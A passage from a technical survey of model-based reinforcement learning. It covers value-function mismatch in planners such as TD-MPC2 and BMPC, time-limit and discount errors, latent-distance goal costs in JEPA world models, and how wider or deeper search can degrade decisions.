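Sikchi and colleagues had found the same mismatch several years earlier in LOOP and called it "actor divergence". LOOP trains its value function with soft actor-critic, a model-free method in which a policy network, the actor, learns to choose actions with a high Q. The planner isn't used in the value updates, which keeps their compute low, but it chooses the actions that fill the buffer.

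Their fix changes the planner so that it draws its first action sequences from a mixture of the actor's proposals and the previous plan. The planner then gives more weight to higher-scoring sequences and samples again. It stops after a few rounds, so the final plan can't move far from those first sequences. Without this restriction, a simulated walker learned poorly.

Lin and colleagues object that a restricted search explores less, and note that LOOP performed worse than the original TD-MPC, which had no restriction. But the two systems also differ in other ways, so the restriction may not be why LOOP did worse. The restriction makes more sense when an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, since it can't test an overestimated action. In that setting, adding LOOP's planner to two existing methods raised their scores by an average of 16 and 29 percent.

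*Dream-MPC* more recently tested a planner that stays close to its policy network. The planner takes five action sequences proposed by the network and improves each with one small step in the direction that raises its score, which requires only 15 evaluations of the world model per decision. With TD-MPC2's trained networks, it averaged 433 on the eight Control Suite tasks, better than the policy network's 367 but far below the usual planner's 657. With networks from a system whose policy is much stronger, it averaged 725, against 711 for the usual planner. Staying close to the policy network does little harm when that network is good, but limits the planner when it is weak.

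Another option is to learn the value of whatever behaviour the buffer contains. Sikchi and colleagues tried this in a variant called LOOP-SARSA, and it performed poorly. They attribute this to the learning target, because the buffer mixes behaviour from every stage of training, including the poor behaviour from early on. This is hard to reconcile with the success of Lin and colleagues' copying variant, which also learned from recorded behaviour. Lin and colleagues' buffer may have held better behaviour, or the rest of TD-MPC2 may have compensated, but no experiment distinguishes these explanations.

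### Training the value on a copy of the planner

BMPC (bootstrapped model predictive control), by Wang and colleagues, has the stronger policy. It keeps TD-MPC2's world model and planner but trains its policy network only to imitate the planner. The planner samples some of its sequences from that network, so as the network improves, the search starts from better proposals and the planner becomes a better one to imitate.

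The imitation targets go out of date as the planner improves. Replanning every training sample would be too slow, so BMPC replans 20 samples at every tenth update and puts the results back in the buffer. This refreshes 0.8 percent of the samples, compared with 99 percent or more in earlier methods. BMPC also changes the value target by simulating one step of the current policy network in the world model and adding the discounted value of the next state to the reward from that step, so old actions from the buffer no longer enter the target.

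On the seven hardest Control Suite tasks, BMPC reached a good score after an average of 90,000 steps, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2. Spieler and Behnke's tests show how close its policy network came to the planner:

| Task | TD-MPC2, planner | TD-MPC2, policy only | BMPC, planner | BMPC, policy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot swing-up | 595 | 551 | 587 | 564 |
| Dog walk | 933 | 298 | 937 | 930 |
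| Humanoid walk | 899 | 142 | 917 | 930 |
| Humanoid with hands, slopes | 237 | 14 | 442 | 250 |

On the first three tasks, BMPC's policy network performs about as well as its planner, so the value function predicts nearly the same future that the planner will produce. A large gap remains on the slopes, where removing the planner lowers BMPC's score by 43 percent and TD-MPC2's by 94 percent.

A better policy network could help by giving the planner better proposals or a better terminal value. Wang and colleagues separated these effects on the running dog and the running humanoid. They gave TD-MPC2's planner proposals from a network that imitated the planner, but left the value function tied to the old policy network. Performance didn't improve, whether the proposals came from the imitating network alone or from both networks. It improved only when the value function learned from the imitating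 network. Because the proposals were better in every version, this is the most direct evidence that the mismatch itself matters.

### A value function that has never seen good behaviour

A value function can also pass an accuracy test and still be useless to a planner. Spieler and Behnke trained TD-MPC2 on the running dog without its planner, so that the policy network chose every action. The resulting value function predicted that network's own rewards with small errors. They then let BMPC's much stronger policy control the dog and asked three value functions to predict its rewards:

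- The one trained without a planner predicted far too little, and gave almost the same value to every episode, good or bad.
- TD-MPC2's usual value function, trained with the planner, also predicted too little. Its errors were much smaller, and it was fairly accurate for episodes with low rewards.
- BMPC's own value function predicted slightly too much and was accurate for the best episodes.

Spieler and Behnke infer that the agent without a planner never reached the states where a dog runs well, so its value network had no training data from them. The low predictions could also be accurate, because V^π really is low in those states if a clumsy policy would soon make the dog fall over from any of them. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but in either case the planner can't use V̂ to choose good running over bad, because V̂ gives both the same score.

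In the same tests, TD-MPC2's predictions on this task started too high, as Lin and colleagues had found, but were too low by the end of training. Spieler and Behnke conclude that the mechanism may be more complex than persistent overestimation. Subtracting a fixed amount from V̂ would therefore make the later errors worse.

### The wrong discount factor

A value function learned for the right policy can still predict the wrong future if its discount factor differs from the planner's. This happened in the earlier choice between 50 now and 1 per step forever, where the network used γ = 0.9 and the planner used 0.99. A network trained with γ = 0.9 predicts the total reward the policy would earn on average if the episode had a 10 percent chance of ending at each step. TD-MPC2 avoids the mismatch by using the same γ in its value target and its planner.

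Rescaling the estimates afterwards doesn't repair the mismatch. Multiplying by 10 raises the steady income from 10 to its correct value of 100, but it misprices a single payment of 100, by an amount that depends on when the payment arrives:

| Payment arrives after | Value at γ = 0.9 | Multiplied by 10 | Correct value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 12.2 | 122 | 82 |
| 50 steps | 0.5 | 5 | 61 |

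The rescaled network would value the earlier payment at more than 20 times the later one, when it is worth only about a third more. The designer has to retrain the value function with the planner's discount factor, or set the planner's discount factor to match the network's.

### Episodes that stop at a time limit

Training usually runs in episodes, and many of them stop only because a clock runs out. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) separates this from endings that belong to the task, such as a robot falling over. The correct target for the last step depends on which kind of ending it is:

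- If the task is really over, the target is r, because nothing follows.
- If only the clock stopped the episode, the target is r + γV̂(s′), because the task would have continued from s′.

Using r in both cases makes the value function too low. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step forever, always in the same state, with γ = 0.99. The true value is 100. If episodes stop after 100 steps, one sample in every hundred has a target of 1, and the rest have 1 + 0.99V. Training settles where V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, which gives about 50. The false endings have the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.98:

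| Episode length | Learned value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 100 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 100 |

An agent trained on 100-step episodes would accept a one-time reward of 60 to stop, and so get 40 less than if it had continued. The cause would not be visible in the planner's settings, because the discount factor there is still 0.99.

The opposite mistake, treating a fall as a time limit, can make values too high because the target then includes V̂ of the fallen state. The episode ended there, so no recorded step begins from that state and training never corrects its value directly. The planner may then put little weight on keeping the robot upright.

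When the time limit is part of the task, as in a game with a fixed number of moves, r is the right target at the end, but the agent also needs the remaining time as an input. The same position can be worth a lot with fifty moves left and nothing with one left, and a value function without that input can only learn an average.

The tasks used to test TD-MPC2 have fixed-length episodes that never end early, so its target always includes the value of the next state. This is correct when the time limit is only a convenience, but a designer who applies the method to a task with real endings has to change the target to leave out the next state's value at those endings.

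Time limits can also distort a test of the value function. If an evaluator adds up the discounted rewards from 100-step episodes at γ = 0.99, a constant reward of 1 per step comes to 63 instead of the 100 it would reach without a time limit, so a perfect value function appears to be 58 percent too high. This can't explain the errors that Lin and colleagues found on Dog-Trot, because those episodes last 500 decisions and the time limit cuts off less than 1 percent of the total for a constant reward.

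Reinforcement learning for language models raises the same issue when an answer reaches its maximum length before it is finished. Scoring the answer as a failure is correct if users will face the same limit, because a cut-off answer is worth nothing to them. The text so far also shows how much room is left, so the model has the information it needs to account for the limit. If the limit exists only to save computing time during training, a score of zero teaches the model that long reasoning fails, even when it would have reached the right answer. Leaving unfinished answers out of training avoids this error, but then the model learns nothing from long attempts that were making no progress. Scoring the unfinished text with a value estimate would correspond to r + γV̂(s′), and the score would be only as good as the model that supplies the estimate.

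## What happens when the terminal cost is a distance to the goal?

TD-MPC2 learns its terminal value from rewards, but many robots have no reward signal. A designer can instead give the robot a picture of the finished task and use the distance between that picture and a plan's last state as the terminal cost. This distance requires neither rewards nor a policy, but it does not account for anything that stands between the robot and the goal.

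### Planning towards a picture

Many of these planners use a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Like TD-MPC2's world model, it encodes each camera image as a latent state and predicts the next latent state instead of pixels. To plan, the robot encodes the goal image as z_g and searches for the H actions that minimise

‖ẑ_H − z_g‖,

where ẑ_H is the predicted latent state after the last action. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) adds up the absolute differences between the numbers in the two latent states. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, use the squared distance, as most of the later planners do. The objective has no stage cost, so the terminal cost decides everything.

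V-JEPA 2's predictor learned from less than 62 hours of robot-arm video. The researchers tested it on real arms in two labs absent from the training data. Given one goal image, it brought the hand to within 4 centimetres of a target position. Picking up an object and placing it elsewhere took three goal images, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The robot planned towards these images in order, for 4, 10 and 4 steps. It succeeded in 80 percent of trials with a cup and 65 percent with a box.

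*V-JEPA 2* says that pick-and-place without the intermediate images requires long-horizon planning, so the people who chose the images in effect did that planning.

### A goal behind a wall

Suppose an agent at (−2, 0) must reach (0, 0) on a grid, moving one cell at a time. A wall fills the cells at x = −1 from y = −2 to y = 2. The shortest way round takes 8 steps:

| Steps taken | Cell | Straight-line distance to goal | Steps left |
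|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−2, 0) | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | (−2, 1) | 2.24 | 7 |
| 2 | (−2, 2) | 2.83 | 6 |
| 3 | (−2, 3) | 3.61 | 5 |
| 4 | (−1, 3) | 3.16 | 4 |
| 5 | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

On the way round the wall, the agent gets no closer to the goal than its starting distance of 2 until step 7. If the terminal cost is the straight-line distance, a planner with a horizon H of 5 or less scores staying put above every plan that ends in another cell. At H = 6 the best detour ties with staying, so the planner still has no reason to leave, and at H = 7 it leaves. The goal is only two cells away, but the horizon has to cover the way round the wall. Adding one cell to each end of the wall makes that route two steps longer.

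The last column is the optimal value function, written as a cost. A one-step planner that uses it as the terminal cost gets round the wall, because the first move lowers the cost from 8 to 7. The straight-line distance is exact on the far side of the wall and 6 too low at the start. This error shrinks along the route, which makes staying at the start look better than it is.

A long horizon creates a different risk when only the last state counts. At H = 9, waiting one step and then leaving also ends at the goal, so it ties with leaving immediately. An agent that always broke the tie in favour of waiting would never leave. Adding a small cost for every step spent away from the goal fixes this.

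Better predictions and better search do not get the agent around the wall. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Aim Short to Reach Far* with an agent that moves along the curve (s, s²) towards a goal at s = 2. If the agent starts between s = −1.5 and s = −1, it has to pass through the bottom of the curve, and its distance to the goal grows on the way down. Even a planner that predicts exactly and always finds the best five-action plan never moves from there.

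### Distance in a learned representation

In open space, straight-line distance at least falls as the agent approaches the goal, but latent distance may not. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, measured latent distance in Two-Room, a simulated square arena divided by a wall with a door. The study used a reproduction of LeWorldModel, a small JEPA world model that many of these studies start from.

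| True distance (arena units) | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Beyond about 80 units from the goal, the latent distance barely changes, and beyond about 120 it falls slightly, so moving away from the goal can lower the cost. The planner reached 94 percent of goals 25 steps away and 26 percent of goals 100 steps away. Of its 37 failures at 100 steps, 26 ended farther from the goal than they began. Inaccurate prediction did not cause these failures. The planner simulated only 25 steps, and even 75 steps ahead the model's error was 19 percent of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

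Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, found the same loss of direction in mazes. They took pairs of neighbouring states and checked how often latent distance picked the one nearer the goal. It was right 99 percent of the time one move (about five actions) from the goal, but only 59 percent of the time six moves away, little better than guessing. Distance in raw pixels lost accuracy just as quickly as distance in V-JEPA 2's latent space, so a better encoder may not help much.

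Robot arms have an additional problem, because the arm fills more of the image than the object it handles. On nine simulated tasks, Sakib and colleagues found that moving the hand 5 centimetres out of place raised the cost 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving the object off target. A planner can therefore lower its cost by putting the hand where the goal image shows it and leaving the object behind. With exact dynamics, the planner solved none of 72 episodes using the usual cost. It solved 65 when the same cost used a frame 20 steps ahead in a demonstration as the goal. The intermediate images in the V-JEPA 2 experiment presumably helped for the same reason.

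### A distance that matches a value function

One fix is to train the encoder so that latent distance reflects travel time. *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) assigns a cost of 1 to each step spent away from the goal and defines V(s, g) as minus the latent distance between state s and goal g. Training pushes V(s, g) towards −1 + γV(s′, g), the Bellman target for this cost. The loss penalises values that are too low more than values that are too high, which moves the estimate towards the value of the quickest recorded route to the goal. The recordings can therefore consist of random movement.

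They tested the planner in a simulated arena with a wall and a door, using recordings with either small or large steps, and in simulated mazes with layouts that did not appear in training:

| Terminal cost | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary JEPA distance | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Value-trained distance | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Value-trained, can differ by direction | 71% | 96% | 63% |

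The directional version did best everywhere, while the symmetric version did slightly worse than the ordinary distance in the mazes. Destrade and colleagues attribute the remaining failures partly to discounting. When the goal is d steps away, one more step changes the exact value by γ^d. With γ = 0.98, this change is 0.82 at 10 steps and 0.02 at 200, so a small error in the network can make it rank two distant states in the wrong order.

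### Counting steps in recordings

*Temporal-Distance-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) trains a cost to predict the number of steps from an earlier frame to a later one in the same recording. This number is only an upper limit on the true distance, because the recorded route may be longer than necessary. Training also penalizes predicted costs that are too low between frames from different recordings, although some of those states may be close. The cost of going from one state to another can differ from the cost of going back.

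On four simulated tasks, they compared this method with LeWorldModel:

| Task | LeWorldModel | Temporal-Distance-JEPA | Cost used by the new planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 97.4% | 100.0% | learned step count |
| Reacher (moving an arm) | 96.0% | 97.0% | learned step count |
| Push-T (pushing a block) | 83.6% | 86.0% | latent distance |
| Cube (moving a cube) | 68.0% | 82.2% | latent distance |

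The first two tasks left little room for improvement. On the other two, the planner used ordinary latent distance, so the gain came from the retrained representation.

On Push-T, the learned step count ranked states by time more accurately than latent distance did, with a correlation of 0.91 compared with 0.79. But planning with the step count succeeded in 69 percent of episodes, compared with 86 percent for latent distance. Nearly all the failures came after the robot had touched the block, when it had to align the block precisely. A cost that measures progress well over a whole recording may be poor at distinguishing between two nearly finished positions, and a short-horizon planner near the goal mostly makes such comparisons.

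Singh tested a learned step count on more distant goals in Two-Room without retraining the world model. Success on goals 100 steps away rose from 26 to 98 percent. A cost that decoded positions from the latent states and computed the straight-line distance between them reached 88 percent. This cost measured distance more accurately, but the learned step count was 24 percent higher for pairs on opposite sides of the wall than for equally distant pairs on the same side.

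### Learning only which state is nearer

A planner compares states, so it does not need the exact number of steps to the goal. *Time-to-Goal* (Yu and Ye, 2026) trains a small network on sets of three frames, taken in order from a recording. The network learns to make the distance from the first frame to the last larger than the distance from the first to the middle, by a fixed margin. The encoder and predictor stay frozen, and the network adds only 1.6 percent to the model's size.

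Yu and Ye ran 50 simulated tasks in each of four environments, with three random seeds, and compared the new cost with latent distance and with *H-JEPA* (2026), which stacks world models so that higher levels set subgoals for lower ones:

| Environment | Latent distance | Time-to-goal cost | H-JEPA, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (a four-legged robot) | 18.0% | 58.7% | 73.3% |
| FourRoom | 40.7% | 78.7% | 96.0% |
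| Push-T | 40.0% | 51.3% | 17.3% |
| Cube | 32.0% | 63.3% | 60.0% |
| Average | 32.7% | 63.0% | 61.7% |

The Cube runs with the new cost also used a shorter initial horizon, two predicted steps instead of four, so the new cost may not account for the whole gain. In the two mazes, the initial horizon was already 115 environment steps, longer than the routes of about 75 and 82 steps, so too short a horizon does not explain why the original planner failed there. That planner improves its plans by following the slope of the cost, and latent distance was probably too flat to guide it.

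Scoring every state in the plan instead of only the last ones cut success on Cube to 4 percent. Yu and Ye suggest that this penalises necessary preparation, such as reaching for the cube. Straight-line distance has the same effect at the wall. If the planner adds up squared distances over the whole plan, the detour totals 50 and staying adds 4 per step, so the planner takes the detour only when H is at least 13. An exact count of the steps left would not cause this problem, because it falls with every step of the best route. The drop on Cube therefore suggests that the learned cost does not fall reliably while the arm prepares its grasp.

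### Aiming at something nearer

Latent distance works well at short range, so a designer can also keep it and give the planner a closer target. Liu and colleagues search the recordings for a segment that starts like the current image and ends like the goal, and aim the planner at the frame five steps into that segment. This raised average success from 9.2 to 59.8 percent on four simulated tasks with goals 100 to 150 actions away, using the same world model and search. LeWorldModel's usual planner, which looks 25 actions ahead instead of five, reached 26.6 percent.

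More search did not make up for a distant target. On every task, two rounds of search towards the nearer target did better than 30 rounds towards the final goal. On Push-T, all 89 successful runs moved away from the goal at some point. When the final goal was the target, 125 runs failed, and 100 of those stalled.

Sakib and colleagues connect frames from many recordings into a graph and find the shortest path through it, which can combine parts of different recordings. The planner then aims for a point a few moves ahead on that path. For goals 200 steps away in a medium-sized maze, this raised success from 13 to 85 percent. Doubling the horizon but keeping the original target gave 12 percent. On Push-T, jumps between recordings can move the block without a push. Penalizing these jumps more heavily and aiming for a closer point raised success from 30 to 71 percent.

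### A search tree and an off-road value function

The graph serves much the same purpose as the search tree that Hatch and Boots use, except that their route planner builds the tree from a map. They tested it on simulated robots in four flat environments, with 50 trees for each. One controller could use the whole tree, and another only the best path in it. With fixed obstacles, the two did about equally well. When moving obstacles appeared that the route planner had not allowed for, the single-path controller failed far more often, while the whole-tree controller failed only slightly more often. The whole-tree controller took about 15 milliseconds per decision, compared with 7 for the single-path controller.

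Distances within the tree account for walls, but to save time, the controller ignores obstacles when it connects the end of a plan to nearby points in the tree. This is safe only if the search radius is too small to reach across a wall. In the grid example, a radius of 2 would connect the agent directly to the goal and bring back the original mistake.

*Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* combines distance to the goal with a learned value function. A driving policy first learns in a simulator to follow waypoints, with penalties for damage and rough movement. The value function then learns to predict how well the vehicle will do on the way to a single waypoint, given the ground ahead. The planner simulates paths of up to 40 metres and scores each point on them by its straight-line distance to the goal and by this value.

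Over 64 simulated drives, the new planner reached the goal 55 times and got stuck 7 times. The baseline, which used distance and a penalty for steep pitch, reached the goal 35 times and got stuck 28 times. The new planner took less direct routes, driving 33 percent farther than the straight-line distance it covered, compared with 7 percent for the baseline. A version that kept updating its value function while driving reached the goal 52 times.

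The value function's training episodes ended at the next waypoint, so it predicts only a short stretch of driving and works more like a learned stage cost than a terminal value. Beyond 40 metres, the planner still relies on straight-line distance, so a ravine that required a longer detour could presumably trap it as the wall traps the grid agent. The search tree does cover the whole route, but its simple model leaves out how the vehicle handles rough ground.

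### Goals far from the training data

Apart from V-JEPA 2's tests on a real robot arm, the closed-loop results for all these planners come from simulation. Hatch and Boots added their method to the navigation software of a real off-road robot but tested it only on a simulated version of the robot. *H-JEPA* improved planning on recorded videos of real robots and lists controlling a physical robot as a next step.

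The simulated tests also mostly stay within the range of the training data. Yu and Ye trained on frames up to 115 steps apart in the mazes and 75 in the other tasks, and no test goal was farther away. The off-road drives covered 70 to 170 metres, chosen to match the training distances. Neither experiment tests the learned cost beyond its training range. Destrade and colleagues expect their values to be less reliable for distant pairs, partly because training contains few examples of them.

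A learned cost can also be unreliable when the goal is familiar, because the planner scores imagined states and the cost may have been trained only on real ones. Singh found that this barely mattered with an accurate world model. With the original LeWorldModel weights, whose predictions drift more, the error in the learned step count was 74 percent higher on imagined states than on real ones. Adding imagined states to the training reduced that increase to 11 percent, but the planner still reached only 34 percent of distant goals, compared with 70 percent when it used the simpler cost based on decoded positions.

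Methods that look up routes in recordings need a recording that covers the route. In a large maze where no single recording did, Sakib and colleagues found that Liu and colleagues' method succeeded in 18 percent of runs, against 76 percent for the graph. Liu and colleagues' method must also be given the rough number of steps to the goal, and a wrong number cut its success in the medium maze from 80 percent to as little as 11 percent. The graph worked better with missing data, and still reached 63 percent of goals in the medium maze with 1 percent of the recordings. But nearer targets help only if the world model can reach them. Two other world models, given the same kind of targets in the medium maze, succeeded in 4 and 20 percent of runs.

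Hatch and Boots' controller assigns an infinite cost to any plan that ends too far from the tree. A robot pushed outside that range can get lost, but an engineer can detect this because every plan then has an infinite cost. A learned distance is finite for every state, even those far from its training data, so the planner keeps acting on it and the engineer gets no such warning.

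## Why can planning further or searching harder make behaviour worse?

With an exact model, a longer horizon tightens the bound on the worst-case loss, but a planner's actual losses can rise. Each extra step multiplies the number of end states the planner compares, and the planner chooses the action that leads towards the one with the highest score. A state can score highest because it is good or because V̂ overestimates its value, and a larger search finds more of both.

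### The best score is usually too high

Suppose a planner compares end states that are all equally good, and V̂ misjudges each one by an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. Any single estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The highest estimate is nearly always too high, because the planner picked it for being high. Its average error grows with the number of options:

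| Options compared | Average overestimate of the winner (standard deviations of one error) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It shrinks when the errors are correlated, because an error shared by all the options doesn't change which one is chosen. If the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the chosen option's average overestimate is √(1 − ρ) times the figure in the table, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Plans that end in similar states have correlated errors, so choosing among a thousand of them produces the same overestimate as choosing among a much smaller number of independent options.

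Real differences between the options also shrink it. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values:

| Gap between neighbouring options (standard deviations of one error) | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
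| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

A planner can overestimate a state's value and still make a good decision. Suppose the true values of the end states and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1. The true value of the best-scoring state is then about 1.1 above average in a search of 10 states, and about 2.3 above average in a search of 1,000. Half of the chosen state's apparent advantage is error in both cases, but the larger search still makes the better choice.

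*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains the usual remedy, which is to move each estimate towards its prior expectation, and to move less reliable estimates further. If all the estimates are equally reliable and have the same prior expectation, this lowers the winning score but doesn't change which option wins.

### When more options make the choice worse

More search can do harm when V̂ is less reliable for some actions than for others. Suppose a familiar action is worth 1 and V̂ estimates its value correctly. The other actions are all worth 0, but V̂'s estimates of them have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5.

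| Unfamiliar options | Highest score among them, on average | Chance that the planner picks one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 21% |
| 100 | 1.25 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | nearly 100% |

Searching harder can often make behaviour worse when the value function is learned, because learned value functions are most accurate in the states the agent visited during training. A wider search mostly adds states it didn't visit.

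Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, took trained Atari agents that already played at a superhuman level and added a search over every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth. Scores fell in many games, sometimes to the level of random play, and they fell most when the search looked only one step ahead. The search used an exact simulator, so model error did not cause the drop.

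In one frame from Breakout, the ball is dropping and the agent should move its paddle left. The value network scores left highest when it evaluates the actions directly. But after one simulated step, it gives the state that follows "left" the lowest value, so the search moves right. The trained agent had mostly moved left in such situations, so the network had little training data on the states that follow other moves and overestimated their values. Across whole games, the search chose the same action as the original agent in only 18 percent of Breakout states and 2 percent of Frostbite states.

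Their analysis also suggests why one step was the worst depth. At depth one, the agent's usual action leads to a single end state, so selection can't inflate its score. But selection does inflate the top score among the other actions, of which Frostbite has 17, because it favours the most overrated one. In a deeper search, the usual action leads to many end states, so selection inflates its score too.

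Hallak and colleagues estimate how much selection favours the unfamiliar actions and subtract that amount from those actions' scores. They base the estimate on the Bellman error, the gap between an action's value and the reward plus discounted value one step later. With this correction, game scores rose with depth in every game and often more than doubled at depth four, though search without the correction did just as well in Asteroids. They also tuned the size of the correction.

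Agents that used the search throughout training needed no correction. In two days of training on the same hardware, an agent with a four-step search reached 17,929 points in Asteroids, compared with 2,093 for a one-step search. The problem in the first experiment therefore came from combining a search with a value function trained without it.

### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem in simulated robots that planned with learned models. Adding TD-MPC2's three-step planner to MR.Q, an agent that learns a dynamics model but normally acts through its policy network, lowered MR.Q's scores on 16 of 17 tasks. The same planner raised TD-MPC2's scores on 12 of the 17, although the two agents' models were about equally accurate.

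Adding the planner made MR.Q's value estimates too high on nearly every task. Chang and colleagues compared the estimates with the rewards that the planner itself earned, so the gap can't be due to the planner's advantage over the policy network, as the gap in Lin and colleagues' measurements might be.

Chang and colleagues address this by training ten value networks and using the lowest of their estimates, both in the training targets and to score the final state of each plan. This changes little where the networks agree, but they tend to disagree in unfamiliar states, and the lowest estimate is then far below the average. The planner therefore rarely chooses plans that end in those states.

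| Average score | MR.Q, no planner | MR.Q with planner | With planner and lowest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Humanoid without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The last column also includes a few smaller changes, but reducing ten networks to two cut the score for the humanoid with hands by 0.40. Averaging the ten networks' estimates at the end of each plan, while still using the lowest estimate in training, cut it by 0.19. On the Control Suite, the remedy undid most of the damage, but the agent still did slightly worse than with no planner.

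Even when V̂ has no error, planning further can make behaviour worse because random search is less likely to find a good long plan. Chang and colleagues describe a task with ten actions at each step, only one of which keeps the agent on the path to a reward. A planner that tries 1,000 random three-step plans has a 63 percent chance of finding one that stays on the path. With 1,000 ten-step plans, the chance is about one in ten million. The model and the value function are both exact in this example, and a one-step planner would solve it easily.

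When the model is learned too, the search can favour plans whose simulated steps are wrong. *Model-based Lookahead Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Pajarinen and Peters, 2019) compared a planner that refined its plans over several rounds with one that only sampled at random. The refining planner found the highest rewards in the model's simulations but did worse than random sampling on two of the harder robot tasks. Hong and colleagues' own planner did about as well with a horizon of 5 as with 20, and it did better when it averaged its best few plans than when it used only the top one.

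### A truck on a simulated highway

*Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* varies the horizon and the terminal cost separately. The simulated truck drives on a three-lane highway among vehicles that react to it. It replans every 0.2 seconds, so even a five-step plan covers only one second. The stage cost penalises unsafe gaps, collisions, lane changes and deviations from a speed of 25 metres per second.

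The researchers compared a terminal cost of zero, a rollout of 10 or 20 steps that follows a simple driving rule, and a value network trained in the same simulator. Each setting ran for 100 episodes of up to five minutes, with noisy measurements of the other vehicles. The table gives the average cost per step, with the share of episodes that ended in a collision in brackets:

| Horizon H | Zero | 10-step rollout | 20-step rollout | Learned |
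|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234,519 (86%) | 65,159 (39%) | 65,150 (43%) | 1,475 (0%) |
| 2 | 1,769 (0%) | 1,072 (0%) | 5,851 (3%) | 585 (0%) |
| 3 | 830 (0%) | 3,261 (1%) | 6,395 (4%) | 329 (0%) |
| 4 | 1,259 (0%) | 3,978 (2%) | 5,129 (4%) | 979 (0%) |
| 5 | 754 (0%) | 2,499 (1%) | 2,390 (2%) | 1,872 (1%) |

With a one-step horizon and no terminal cost, the objective covers only the current state and action. Braking is penalised immediately but its benefit comes later, so the truck kept driving at 25 metres per second until it hit something. Adding a second step brought the next state into the objective and prevented the collisions. The learned terminal cost also prevented them with only one step.

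The learned cost did best at three steps and worst at five, but the results varied a lot between episodes. At three steps, the standard deviation across episodes was 1,488, more than four times the average. Dividing it by 10, the square root of the number of episodes, gives a standard error of about 149 for the average. Treating the episodes in different settings as independent, the main comparisons come out as follows:

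| Comparison | Difference in cost | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, 1 step against 3 | 1,146 | 5.1 |
| Learned, 2 steps against 3 | 256 | 1.3 |
| Learned, 5 steps against 3 | 1,543 | 1.8 |
| Zero at 5 steps against learned at 3 | 425 | 1.7 |

Only the first difference is well supported. The study's main claim, that a learned cost with a short horizon beats a zero cost with a longer one, rests on the last difference, and 100 episodes are too few to establish it. The learned cost also made the truck slower, at about 21 metres per second instead of 22.6.

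A single collision accounts for much of the uncertainty at five steps. The reported spreads imply that the other 99 episodes averaged about 1,060, still 2.8 standard errors above the three-step average of 329. But 329 is the lowest of 21 averages in the study, including one for the learned policy without a planner, so it is probably low partly by chance. In a second set of runs, without measurement noise, the learned cost did best at two steps, with 257. Three steps gave 1,015 with one collision, and five steps were again the worst, at 2,178 with two collisions. Five steps therefore seem too many for this learned cost, but the evidence doesn't favour three over two.

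The study doesn't isolate the cause. The controller assumes that other vehicles keep their lanes and current acceleration, which becomes less accurate further ahead. A longer plan also gives the search more end states to choose from. The zero-cost controller used the same predictions and didn't get worse at five steps, which is weak evidence that errors in the learned cost are responsible.

The 20-step rollouts generally did worse than the 10-step ones. At horizons of two to five steps, they led to 13 collisions in 400 episodes, compared with 4 for the 10-step rollouts. Without measurement noise, the counts were 45 and 8, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. The rollouts assume that no other vehicle changes lanes, so they miss vehicles that cut in, and a longer rollout relies on that assumption for longer. At horizons of one and five steps, the two rollout lengths had about the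 same cost in the noisy runs.

### When deeper search misjudges a game

Game researchers noticed in the early 1980s that deeper search could lead to worse moves, and called this lookahead pathology. They found it in artificial games searched by minimax, which assumes that each player makes the move that is best for them.

A small example shows how searching deeper can make play worse. Every position is either won or lost for the player to move, each player always has two moves, and the evaluation is wrong about 10 percent of positions, chosen at random. The planner must choose between a winning move and a losing one, and it picks at random if they look equal. The game can be unforgiving, meaning that a player who can win always has exactly one winning move, or forgiving, meaning that after the first choice both moves always lead to the same result.

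| Half-moves searched | Wrong choices, unforgiving game | Wrong choices, forgiving game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 14% | 10% |
| 3 | 17% | 3% |
| 4 | 23% | 4% |
| 5 | 27% | 0.3% |

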